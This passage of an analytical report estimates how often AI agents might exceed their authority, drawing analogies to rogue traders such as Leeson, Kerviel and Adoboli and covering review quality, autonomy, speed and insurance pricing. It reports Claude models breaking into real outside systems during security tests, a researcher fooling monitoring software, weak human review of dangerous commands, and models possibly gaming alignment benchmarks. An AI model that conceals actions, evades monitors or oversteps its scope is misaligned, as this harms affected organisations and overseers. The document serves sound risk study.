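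| Unit | What raises the count without adding chances to do harm | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Longer reasoning; reading the same documents again at each step | None |
| Tool call | Searches, status checks and repeated attempts | None that banks record |
| Task | Splitting one job into several, or sharing it among several agents | An assignment |
| Action with side effects | Making one change in many small steps | A trade or payment |

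The last column matters most for converting from human rates. Nobody knows how many tokens a rogue trader would have used, so no one can calculate a human rate per token. Tokens and tool calls can help scale a rate from one group of AI agents to another if the agents work in similar ways.

Substituting tool calls for decisions can cause a large error. Suppose each of an agent's 500,000 annual decisions is a tool call that follows nine searches. The agent then makes 5 million tool calls a year, and a company that multiplied them by the traders' rate per decision would expect ten events instead of one. Repeated attempts also add to the count. In 51.2% of the runs where BACKDROP's agents mishandled an unclear error message, the app refused their retries, so a log of attempted changes would have included many that changed nothing.

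Tasks have the opposite problem as a unit, because they are getting longer. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If the tasks companies assign grew at the same pace, they would be eight times as long after a year, and last year's rate per task would be out of date.

Actions with side effects are the best of the four measures, but their number depends on how the software splits work into commands. An agent can delete a table of a million customers with one command or delete each customer separately, which does the same harm but counts as a million actions instead of one.

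### Three insurance proposals

Insurance researchers have started to build these units into prices. Trout and colleagues set out a formula for the premium:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The system factor reflects the agent's design and safeguards, and the accumulation factor allows for one fault that affects many customers at once. Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues consider this crude, since one firm may occasionally use AI to summarise documents while another of the same size runs many customer-service agents. They prefer to measure usage directly, by the number of model requests or tokens, much as some motor insurers collect driving data from commercial vehicles. Light users would then stop subsidising heavy ones. An index in the same paper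 similarly divides AI incidents by usage.

The formula works only if probability and exposure use the same unit. If severity is $1 million, the profit margin is 10% and the three other factors are each 1, the shared example's figures give a premium of $1.1 million by decisions, $111,000 by opportunities and $11,100 by trader-years. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating probability from tests of the agent until insurers have enough claims. These tests usually give failures per task, which an insurer cannot multiply by tokens without knowing how many tokens a task takes.

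Some of these researchers have a commercial interest in the market they describe. Trout and three co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of the rest are at universities and research institutes. Readers can easily check the case for measuring usage without trusting any of them, but their prediction that insurance cover worth billions is achievable by 2030 deserves more caution.

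Chen, an academic at National Chengchi University, proposes software that assesses each action separately. Before an agent acts, the software sorts the action into one of seven classes. Three require no reserve: reading, adding a record, and paying out a sum below a fixed cap. The other four are changing a record, destroying data irreversibly, paying a larger sum, and making a commitment to an outside party. For these, the software sets aside a reserve from a fixed budget. If the budget is too small, it substitutes a harmless alternative, such as drafting the payment for a person to approve.

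A charge that varies by action solves part of the problem with counting decisions, because a million searches add nothing to it and a large refund adds more than a small one. In Chen's tests, the reserve needed to release half of the agents' requested authority varied 22-fold across four settings, including database changes and airline bookings, so a flat charge per action would probably have suited none of them well.

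Chen's guarantee holds even if actions are not independent, provided each reserve is adequate given everything that has happened so far. The software allows each action a small chance of costing more than its reserve, and the chance that at least one action does so can't exceed the sum of those chances. To keep the total risk to 5% over 1,000 actions, each action may have a chance of 0.005%. Over long periods, the reserves become very demanding. Spread over the company's 500 million decisions, the same 5% would leave each action a chance of 1 in 10 billion, and no insurer has data that could support such a figure.

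The charges are cautious reserves, so adding them up does not give an expected loss. An analyst also should not use the number of proposed actions as the denominator. Chen found that three models differed in how many further proposals they made after the software refused one. Counting proposals would give the most persistent model the largest exposure, and therefore the lowest rate of harm per action, even though persistence after a refusal is a reason for concern.

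*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses a larger unit called an episode, which combines one customer, one task and the trace, the full record of what the agent did. Linked actions stay in the same episode, so five partial refunds within one task count as one unit. The method scores each action on five properties, including how much it could affect and whether anyone can reverse it. Reversibility can override the other four, so an action that only reads data scores zero.

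On 25,000 simulated episodes, a flat price for each AI product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700. Prices based on the customer and the type of task did better, and prices based on the full trace missed by $569. Because the simulated losses came from the method's own scoring rules, the small error is evidence that the trace contains the information those rules need, but not that the prices would match real claims. On 5,000 real traces from coding agents, the score ranked a riskier run above a safer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

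The work on real traces also suggests that more actions do not always mean more risk. In coding, a run with many consequential actions is often a sign of trouble, but in customer service an agent can fail because a policy stopped it from acting, and the trace of such a failure may be short.

Pricing by episode applies only to agents with a defined role and fixed permissions, because an insurer needs comparable histories to set a price. It also assumes that each risk begins and ends with a single task. Kerviel's concealment lasted nearly three years, and an insurer that priced each day's work as a separate episode would have had to link hundreds of episodes to recognize them as one fraud.

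## Dividing by degree of autonomy

Counting decisions gives a payment that a manager approved in advance the same weight as one that nobody looked at. Dividing by autonomy, meaning how far an agent acts without another party checking it before the effects occur, ought to distinguish the two. But autonomy is the hardest denominator to use because it comes in degrees and, unlike years, dollars or trades, has no natural unit for a bank to count. Research on AI agents also lacks a standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

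### Authority, checks and the ability to undo

Autonomy covers an agent's authority to act without asking, the time or number of actions between checks, and the ability to undo the result. These can vary separately. In an example from *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, a user tells an agent to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. With the same instruction and access, the agent could move an image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently.

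Leeson had little authority to trade, but he also controlled the office that recorded his trades, so no independent person checked his work. According to a debate in the British Parliament (Hansard, 1995), some information about the account where he hid his losses reached London, but no one there analysed it.

Adoboli had more authority and was checked more often. His desk could trade on the bank's own account, with limits of $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. UBS ran a daily reconciliation, which compares two sets of records to find trades that do not match.

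A coding agent with automatic approval has wide authority because it can run most commands without asking, but its user may still check on it often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works for a median of about 45 seconds before it stops.

| Agent | Authority granted | Between checks | Ability to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
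| Trader with daily reconciliation | Moderate: set products and position limits | One day | The bank can close the position but not recover the loss |
| Leeson | Narrow: low-risk trades between two exchanges | Two and a half years | As above |
| Coding agent with automatic approval | Wide: most commands its user could run | Often under a minute, sometimes hours | Good for most code changes, poor for deleted data or published secrets |

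The coding agent is the most autonomous of the three by authority and the least by the other two measures. Leeson is the most autonomous by time between checks and the least by authority. A single ranking would depend on how much weight the analyst gave each column.

Measuring by time can also give a different result from measuring by actions. If an AI agent and a trader in the shared example are each checked once a day, the agent makes nearly 70 times as many decisions between checks.

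### Why a level cannot be a denominator

Most published scales sort agents into levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for use inside the oil company ExxonMobil, with separate five-point scales for what an agent can do and what the company allows it to do.

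| Level | Role of the user (Feng and colleagues) | Autonomy the company allows (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The agent does single tasks when a person calls it |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | The agent advises and people act |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback while the agent leads | The agent acts, with approval, a way to reverse the action or a way to limit the harm |
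| 4 | Approver: removes obstacles and signs off on consequential actions | People set goals and limits but do not approve steps |
| 5 | Observer: can only switch the agent off | People set policy and the agent runs operations |

Feng and colleagues expect a person to sign off on consequential actions at level 4, while Zheng and colleagues allow a level 4 agent to take irreversible actions without asking. Scales from different fields differ more widely. Among those that *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) compares, a level 4 medical robot makes decisions under human oversight, whereas a level 4 AI system on another scale acts first and informs people afterwards.

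Even a scale that everyone accepted would not work as a denominator, because its levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Suppose traders work at level 2 and AI agents at level 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Dividing 4 by 2 implies that the agents have twice the autonomy. If the same levels were numbered from 0 to 4, the agents would have three times as much, and if each level were worth double the one below, they would have four times as much. All three numberings preserve the order, so the scale gives no basis for choosing between them, but an estimate of 1 event would become 2, 3 or 4 depending on which was used.

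An analyst can sort cases by autonomy level and calculate a separate rate for each level. That avoids the arithmetic problem but needs far more data. Ten rogue traders spread evenly over five levels would leave two cases per level, and the upper end of the interval around a count of two is thirty times the lower end. The sorting would also be rough, because one agent can work at several levels in an afternoon. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that companies can adjust autonomy for each task and tool.

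Tests can confuse autonomy with ability as well. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent first tries a task alone, then gets increasing help until it succeeds. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level. This is closer to what a company wants to know, but the test would give a low autonomy grade to an agent that runs unsupervised and does its job badly.

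### What agents do in practice

Much of the public data on autonomy in real use comes from Anthropic, which can see how customers use its models. In a February 2026 study, it had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Staff who checked the method by hand found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

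Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median stretch of work hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%. These figures reflect how much autonomy people allow, whereas METR's time horizons measure the length of task a model can complete.

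Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, with about five in novices' sessions and twelve in experts'. It therefore did more between instructions when the user was better able to judge its work.

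Agents' authority has grown too. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, found that tools which let agents change things directly rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The study measures use by downloads, which don't show whether agents then call the tools. Companies may be becoming more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% allowed some changes to live systems without human review or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The 19-point fall in one month is probably partly due to differences in who answered.

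Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar tool calls for autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while agents moving reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 and 4.8. Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons, not precise measurements. The scale has more steps than autonomy levels do, but it has the same defect, because a score of 8 does not mean twice the autonomy of a 4.

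### Counting decisions that take effect unreviewed

A usable measure needs a true zero and units that can be added, and the number of decisions that take effect unreviewed has both. A decision takes effect when undoing it becomes costly or impossible, and it is unreviewed if nobody independent of the agent has examined it by then. The measure therefore reflects both how often decisions are checked and whether they can be undone. If a user looks through the Trash every week, an image that an agent put there is reviewed in time, but one that it permanently deleted is not. For a trade, an evening reconciliation may come too late, because the price can move before then.

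Suppose 10% of the traders' 5 billion decisions in the shared example took effect unreviewed. The ten events then arose from 500 million unreviewed decisions, which gives a rate of 2 per 100 million. The company's AI agents make 500 million decisions a year, and the estimate depends on how many of those go unreviewed:

| Share of AI decisions unreviewed | Unreviewed decisions | Expected AI events |
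|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 million | 0.2 |
| 10% | 50 million | 1 |
| 50% | 250 million | 5 |
| 100% | 500 million | 10 |

At 10%, the agents get as much review as the traders, and the result matches the estimate from all decisions. Unlike that estimate, this one falls when the company adds review. However, it does not account for authority, so an unreviewed $10 refund counts the same as an unreviewed $1 million transfer.

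Nobody has measured the share of traders' decisions that go unreviewed, so it is the weakest part of the estimate. If supervisors missed only 1% of traders' decisions, the AI agents would cause 50 events at a 50% unreviewed share. If an analyst counted only approval before the trade as review, nearly all of the traders' decisions would be unreviewed, and the same agents would cause about 0.5 events. The analyst has to use the same definition of review for traders and AI agents.

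Whether an action can be undone matters just as much for AI agents. Anthropic's figures imply that at least 27% of tool calls had no human involved, which would give 2.7 events if the same share applied to decisions. But if only irreversible actions take effect before anyone can review them, the share is at most 0.8%, and the estimate falls to 0.08. The comparison is rough because many tool calls only read data and so are not decisions.

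### Reviews that catch nothing

Rogue trading offers plenty of evidence that reviewed decisions carry risk, but the measure assumes they carry none. One of Adoboli's false trades appeared as an exception on UBS's daily reconciliation from mid-July 2011 until he reversed it in August. That month he also asked the staff who verify profits to suspend or adjust entries worth $1.6 billion, and the FSA found that a junior controller did not challenge him adequately. The operations staff saw their job as helping traders clear discrepancies.

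Kerviel's case supports both sides. His desk had no manager from 12 January to 1 April 2007, and he approved the March earnings of his own main trading account. His hidden positions had never exceeded €135 million before 2007, but by late March he had one of €5.5 billion. That fits the idea that the danger begins when review stops. But a new manager arrived in April, and the position still grew fivefold by the end of June. Société Générale's inspectors found that control staff had mostly followed their procedures. An investigating committee counted 75 red flags between June 2006 and early 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bank ignored warning signs*. These cases can't show how often review typically fails, though, because traders who are stopped at the first warning don't become well-known cases.

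For AI agents, researchers can measure how much review catches. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

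Anthropic sells the product that did better. Its testers also had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Still, developers at work approve 97% of such requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure is weak evidence of carelessness on its own, but users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. They seem to review plans more carefully than repeated requests to approve commands.

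*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem worsens with time. Users who approve request after request stop paying attention, and those who rarely do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. If so, a company that raises its reviewed share from 50% to 98% without hiring more reviewers may get less from each review.

An analyst can correct for weak review by counting the decisions that nobody would have stopped. If u is the unreviewed share and c is the share of harmful decisions that review catches:

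unchecked share = u + (1 − u) × (1 − c)

If 2% of AI agents' decisions go unreviewed and reviewers catch 13.6% of the bad decisions they see, about 87% of bad decisions go uncaught. The next table shows how this changes the estimate of 0.2 events.

| Harmful decisions caught in review: traders | Harmful decisions caught in review: AI agents | Expected AI events |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.2 |
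| 100% | 13.6% | 8.7 |
| 13.6% | 13.6% | 0.99 |
| 13.6% | 89% | 0.15 |

When review is equally poor for both groups, the estimate returns almost to 1, the figure obtained by counting all decisions. The quality of review then matters much more than its nominal amount, and a company can test that quality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests planting wrong but harmless proposals to see whether reviewers notice them, and blocking these proposals before they take effect.

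### Trust that an agent has earned

Data divided by degree of autonomy are hard to interpret because companies do not assign autonomy at random. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements once agents demonstrate reliability. This is sensible management, but it means the agents with the least review will tend to be the ones that behaved best.

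Suppose half of the company's agents are proven and attempt one harmful act per 100 million decisions, while the other half are new and attempt 20. Each half makes 250 million decisions a year, and review stops every attempt it covers. The company leaves 90% of the proven agents' decisions unreviewed and 10% of the new agents'. It will see about 2 events a year from the proven agents and 5 from the new ones, so autonomy will look harmless. If it then leaves 90% of the new agents' decisions unreviewed too, they will cause 45 events a year.

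A good record can also be false. Leeson's invented profits at one point made up over 60% of the revenue from Barings' worldwide derivatives business, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, and his managers did not question them until it was too late. His apparent success helped protect the arrangement that let him invent the profits. Feng and colleagues have a similar worry that AI agents might gradually persuade inattentive users to approve riskier actions.

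However, fewer approvals do not always mean less oversight. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Interruptions work well for code, which people can test and restore, but they would not recover money that an agent has already sent.

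### Denominator or multiplier

The argument for using unreviewed decisions as the denominator is that harm can get through when nobody reviews a decision. If a competent reviewer would stop unauthorised payments, a million more payments under the same review add little risk, but a count of all payments would wrongly treat them as new exposure. Software can log the number of unreviewed decisions, and managers can reduce it.

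The alternative is to estimate events from another exposure measure and multiply by a factor for autonomy. An unsupervised agent with nothing to do causes no harm, so the autonomy factor has to multiply another quantity, such as time worked or opportunities. In the example, 50% of the AI agents' decisions are unreviewed, five times the traders' share. A multiplier of 5 would raise the estimate from 0.01 to 0.05 by trader-years, from 0.1 to 0.5 by opportunities, and from 1 to 5 by decisions. The last result is the same as dividing by unreviewed decisions, because that method assumes that events per decision rise in proportion to the unreviewed share (a scaling exponent of 1).

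Making autonomy an explicit multiplier allows a smaller exponent. If review catches 13.6% of harmful decisions in both groups, raising the unreviewed share from 10% to 50% increases the number of events by about 6%, an exponent of about 0.04. A multiplier can also use ordinal levels, with a separate value for each, but someone has to supply those values. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that risk rises as people cede control, which gives the direction of the effect but not its size. A company could measure the size for its own agents by randomly assigning similar tasks to more or less review, in a test environment where harmful actions have no effect. Random assignment would also remove the bias from earned trust.

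The multiplier seems better than using unreviewed decisions as the denominator when converting rogue trading rates to AI agents. Both require a guess about how well supervisors reviewed traders, but with the multiplier the guess stays visible and an analyst can vary it. Unreviewed decisions are more useful for comparing one group of AI agents with another, because both groups have logs and planted errors can show how much their reviewers catch.

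Some of autonomy's effect belongs in severity rather than the event rate, because a later check or the ability to undo a trade limits the loss without preventing the first unauthorised trade. An analyst who estimates severity from cases that ran for years has already included the effect of late discovery and should not also raise the event rate for it. Similarly, a rule requiring approval for any payment above $10,000 may already have reduced the agent's reachable capital, in which case lowering the autonomy multiplier for the same rule would count it twice.

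## Adjusting for speed and capability without counting them twice

Speed is even easier to count twice than a payment limit, because it affects an estimate in three ways. A fast agent makes more decisions in a year, which may raise the event rate by leading it to exceed its authority more often. Once it has done so, it can lose money faster, which increases severity. But software can also check an agent's work faster than a supervisor can check a trader's, which reduces severity by giving the loss less time to grow. If an analyst applies a single "speed factor" of 100, readers can't tell which of these effects it represents.

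### The same hundred twice

In the shared example, an AI agent makes 500,000 decisions a year, 100 times a trader's 5,000. Multiplying the trader-year estimate of 0.01 events by 100 gives 1, which is the estimate by decisions. Writing out the exposures shows why:

10 × (1,000 × 500,000) ÷ (1,000,000 × 5,000) = 1

The first bracket already includes the agents' pace. An analyst who multiplies this answer by 100 again because AI agents are a hundred times faster gets 100 events a year. This is the same as setting the scaling exponent g to 2, so that doubling an agent's pace would quadruple its misconduct. That could conceivably be true if working faster made each decision riskier, but the cause would then be weaker checking of each decision, which the analyst should measure directly.

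Partial overlaps are harder to spot. The estimate of 0.044 events treats every 2,000 hours of work as one agent-year, so it already includes an AI agent's longer hours. Any further adjustment for pace should be at most a factor of 23, the ratio of decisions per hour, which again gives about 1 event (0.044 × 23). Multiplying by the full 100 gives 4.4 events because it counts the longer hours twice.

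In the next table, "yes" means an analyst who has evidence may still adjust for the difference, and "no" means the denominator already includes it.

| Denominator | Decisions per year | Size of account | Share of decisions reviewed | Number of mistakes worth hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader-years, one per running copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trader-years, one per 2,000 hours | Decisions per hour only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
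| Delegated capital | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decisions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opportunities | No | Yes | Only checks after the act | No |
| Unreviewed decisions | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The table leaves out the speed of loss because speed changes severity and so can't overlap with any event rate. It does overlap with a loss rate, such as dollars lost per trader-year, because those losses grew at a human pace and continued for as long as human supervisors allowed. An analyst who starts from a loss rate has to replace its severity with a new estimate instead of multiplying it.

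### Loss speed and time to detection

A simple formula for the replacement uses reachable capital, the most that the agent could in fact lose:

loss = the smaller of reachable capital and (loss per hour × hours to detection)

Suppose a rogue trader loses $250,000 an hour for a working year of 2,000 hours, and an AI agent loses money a hundred times as fast.

| Case | Loss per hour | Hours to detection | Reachable capital | Loss |
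|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | $0.25 million | 2,000 | $5 billion | $500 million |
| AI agent, quick detection | $25 million | 2 | $5 billion | $50 million |
| AI agent, detection as slow as the trader's | $25 million | 2,000 | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| AI agent, hard cap | $25 million | 2 | $1 million | $1 million |

With quick detection, the faster agent loses a tenth as much as the trader, because the company finds the problem a thousand times sooner. The two would lose the same amount if the company took 20 hours to detect the agent's problem. With a hard cap, the agent reaches its limit in 2.4 minutes, so any check that takes longer than that comes too late to reduce the loss.

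Speed can affect both frequency and severity in the estimate, provided that the estimate also includes detection time. If 1,000 traders together had 0.01 events a year at $500 million each, they would cost $5 million a year. If events did rise in proportion to decisions, the AI agents would have one event a year at $50 million, ten times the traders' annual cost. Multiplying the traders' $5 million by 100 for more events and by 100 for faster loss gives $50 billion a year. That figure depends on two unstated assumptions, that the company takes 2,000 hours to notice each event and that nothing limits what an agent can lose.

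Knight Capital, an American broker, is a real example of how fast an automated system can cause a loss. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the failure on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, so orders carrying that switch activated the old function on the eighth server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that signalled when a customer's order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. The server therefore kept buying and selling. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

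Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute, or $610 million an hour. The figure is approximate because Knight still had to get rid of the unwanted shares afterwards. Leeson's £827 million over two and a half years comes to about $0.26 million per working hour, at 2,000 hours a year and about $1.60 to the pound. Knight lost money about 2,300 times as fast, but lost only about a third as much in total because the episode ended the same morning.

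Knight's loss was an honest error, so it is evidence about severity and not about how often agents deliberately exceed their authority. Excluding trades made after the onset from the exposure makes a negligible difference for human traders but matters more at Knight's speed. At the shared example's 5,000 decisions per trader per year, counting the 4 million trades that resulted from one missed server would add 800 trader-years to the denominator.

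Knight's checks ran at human speed. Its systems sent staff 97 automated e-mails about the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, lagged when trading was heavy and could not stop orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, together more than 3,300 times the account's limit.

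According to the SEC, Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. If one had enforced the $2 million limit on this account, then at the orders' average pace it would have stopped them in under a second. Knight's final loss was about 7% of its combined positions, which on $2 million would be about $140,000.

Break-ins by AI agents can also go undetected for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' real systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic didn't find one January 2026 break-in until August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of records. It then searched 481 million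 transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million flagged by an initial screen, and found no further cases as serious.

No bank could reread its records on that scale, but the search helped only after someone had directed it to the right files. An analyst who assumes that AI agents will be caught in two hours because software reads quickly is therefore also assuming that someone at the company will soon know which files to search. The loss formula uses the hours during which the loss keeps growing, so seven months is the wrong figure if the harm ended with the test run. A hidden trading position would have kept losing money until August.

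The assumption of a steady loss per hour is also crude, and it understates the value of early detection for positions like Leeson's. His losses quadrupled in his last two months, so catching him at the end of 1994 would have avoided three-quarters of them, far more than a steady rate implies.

### Capability can raise or lower the loss

A more capable agent makes fewer honest mistakes, so it has fewer failures to hide. It may also be better at hiding those that remain, and companies tend to give capable agents wider access. The first effect lowers risk and the other two raise it, so greater capability could increase or decrease risk overall.

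No single capability multiplier can be right in every situation, because the effect of a better model on expected loss depends on whether losses are capped and whether the cap changes. Suppose the company's agents have 0.1 events a year, as estimated by opportunities, and each event costs $50 million because detection takes two hours. The expected loss is $5 million a year. A better model then makes half as many mistakes worth hiding but conceals its actions for four times as long. The company now expects 0.05 events a year at $200 million each, or $10 million a year. With a hard cap of $1 million per event, the better model would instead reduce the expected loss from $100,000 to $50,000 a year, because longer concealment couldn't increase a loss already at the cap. If the company then raised the cap to $3 million because the model is better, the expected loss would rise to $150,000 a year.

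Direct evidence on concealment is limited. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that models at the time would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. An agent's ability to hide therefore depends partly on whether the company reads its working notes, whereas a bank can't read a trader's thoughts.

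### Why a time horizon is not a multiplier

The best-known measure of agents' capability is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year.

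Multiplying the event rate by the horizon would raise the company's estimate from 0.01 to 0.1 after one year and to 1 after two, even if the company ran the same number of agents in the same jobs. But the horizon measures whether a model can finish assigned work, not how often it exceeds its authority. Similarly, a bank would not multiply a trader's risk by the length of the longest project he can complete.

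METR (2026) cautions that the horizon represents the human labour a model can replace, and that models usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do. The horizon therefore does not measure how long a model runs unattended. Using it to adjust for pace would confuse the amount of labour replaced with the speed of the work, and would overlap with any denominator based on decisions.

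The time horizon is also imprecise and specific to a type of work. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an elevenfold range. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required using a computer by sight. Models' judgement lags too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR's staff asked models to invent new evaluations, they found none of the results useful. Nobody knows whether skill at deceiving a supervisor grows more like skill at coding or at designing evaluations.

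Long concealment also depends on a level of reliability that the horizon does not capture. Kerviel made 1,071 false entries. If an agent needed that many to succeed, each independently of the others, its chance of never failing would be:

| Chance that each entry succeeds | Chance that all 1,071 succeed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 47,000 |
| 99.9% | 34% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

Knowing that a model succeeds half the time on long tasks doesn't tell us where it falls in this table. METR says that estimating horizons at 99% reliability or above would require much larger and better benchmarks, including about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task length. The calculation makes concealment look harder than it was for Kerviel, whose employer missed dozens of warning signs. An agent with a forgiving supervisor could likewise fail many times and carry on.

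### A low risk that depends on weak models

The step from 99% to 99.9% in the table raises the chance of lasting concealment about 16,000-fold, so a multiplier measured just before such a step would be useless once it had happened.

Anthropic's risk assessment has this weakness. The company judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

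If the risk is low because the models are weak, the low figure stops applying when they improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, Anthropic has already raised the rating from "very low" in its previous report. An analyst who uses a capability factor should therefore tie it to a named model and set it again for the next one.

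However, the review is about catastrophes, such as a model sabotaging safety research, and ordinary losses require much less skill. A model too weak to undermine an AI developer may still be able to empty an account whose password it holds. "Low risk" in Anthropic's sense therefore does not justify a small multiplier for losses of the size in the shared example.

### Whether AI agents are more willing than traders

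Propensity is how likely an agent is to misbehave when it has the opportunity and the ability. The human rate reflects traders' fear of dismissal and prison and their hopes of a bonus, whereas whatever functions as an AI agent's motives comes from training. A propensity factor, p, would correct for the difference:

expected AI events = estimate at human willingness × p

There is a case for setting p well above 1. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise set by the UK AI Security Institute. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 36%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and the other break-ins to poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning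 and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither fault depends on greed, and the threat of prison would presumably do little to reduce either.

But the exercise asked the model to break into a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. No bank has put 43 traders through a comparable test, so there is no human rate to divide by. The 21% also includes any action beyond the intended scope, whether or not the model hid it, which is a wider category than rogue trading.

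One argument for a p below 1 is that agents lack some of the motives traders have. A trader who hides a loss is often protecting his bonus or reputation, and an agent has no personal account to rescue. A company can also retrain a model after an incident, or replace every copy at once. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without major incidents. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found only four serious break-ins.

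Four in 481 million is reassuring only if many of those transcripts offered a chance to break into something. The rate is about 25 million times lower than nine in 43. The two counts cover different models and different thresholds of seriousness, but most of that gap must come from differences in opportunity, which p is supposed to leave out. A few weeks without a detected incident are also weaker evidence about concealed misconduct than about accidents, and they don't show whether an agent was unwilling to misbehave or unable to.

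The third option is to leave p unset. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports this indirectly. She writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. If she is right, a good score could come from a well-behaved model or from one that recognises it is being tested.

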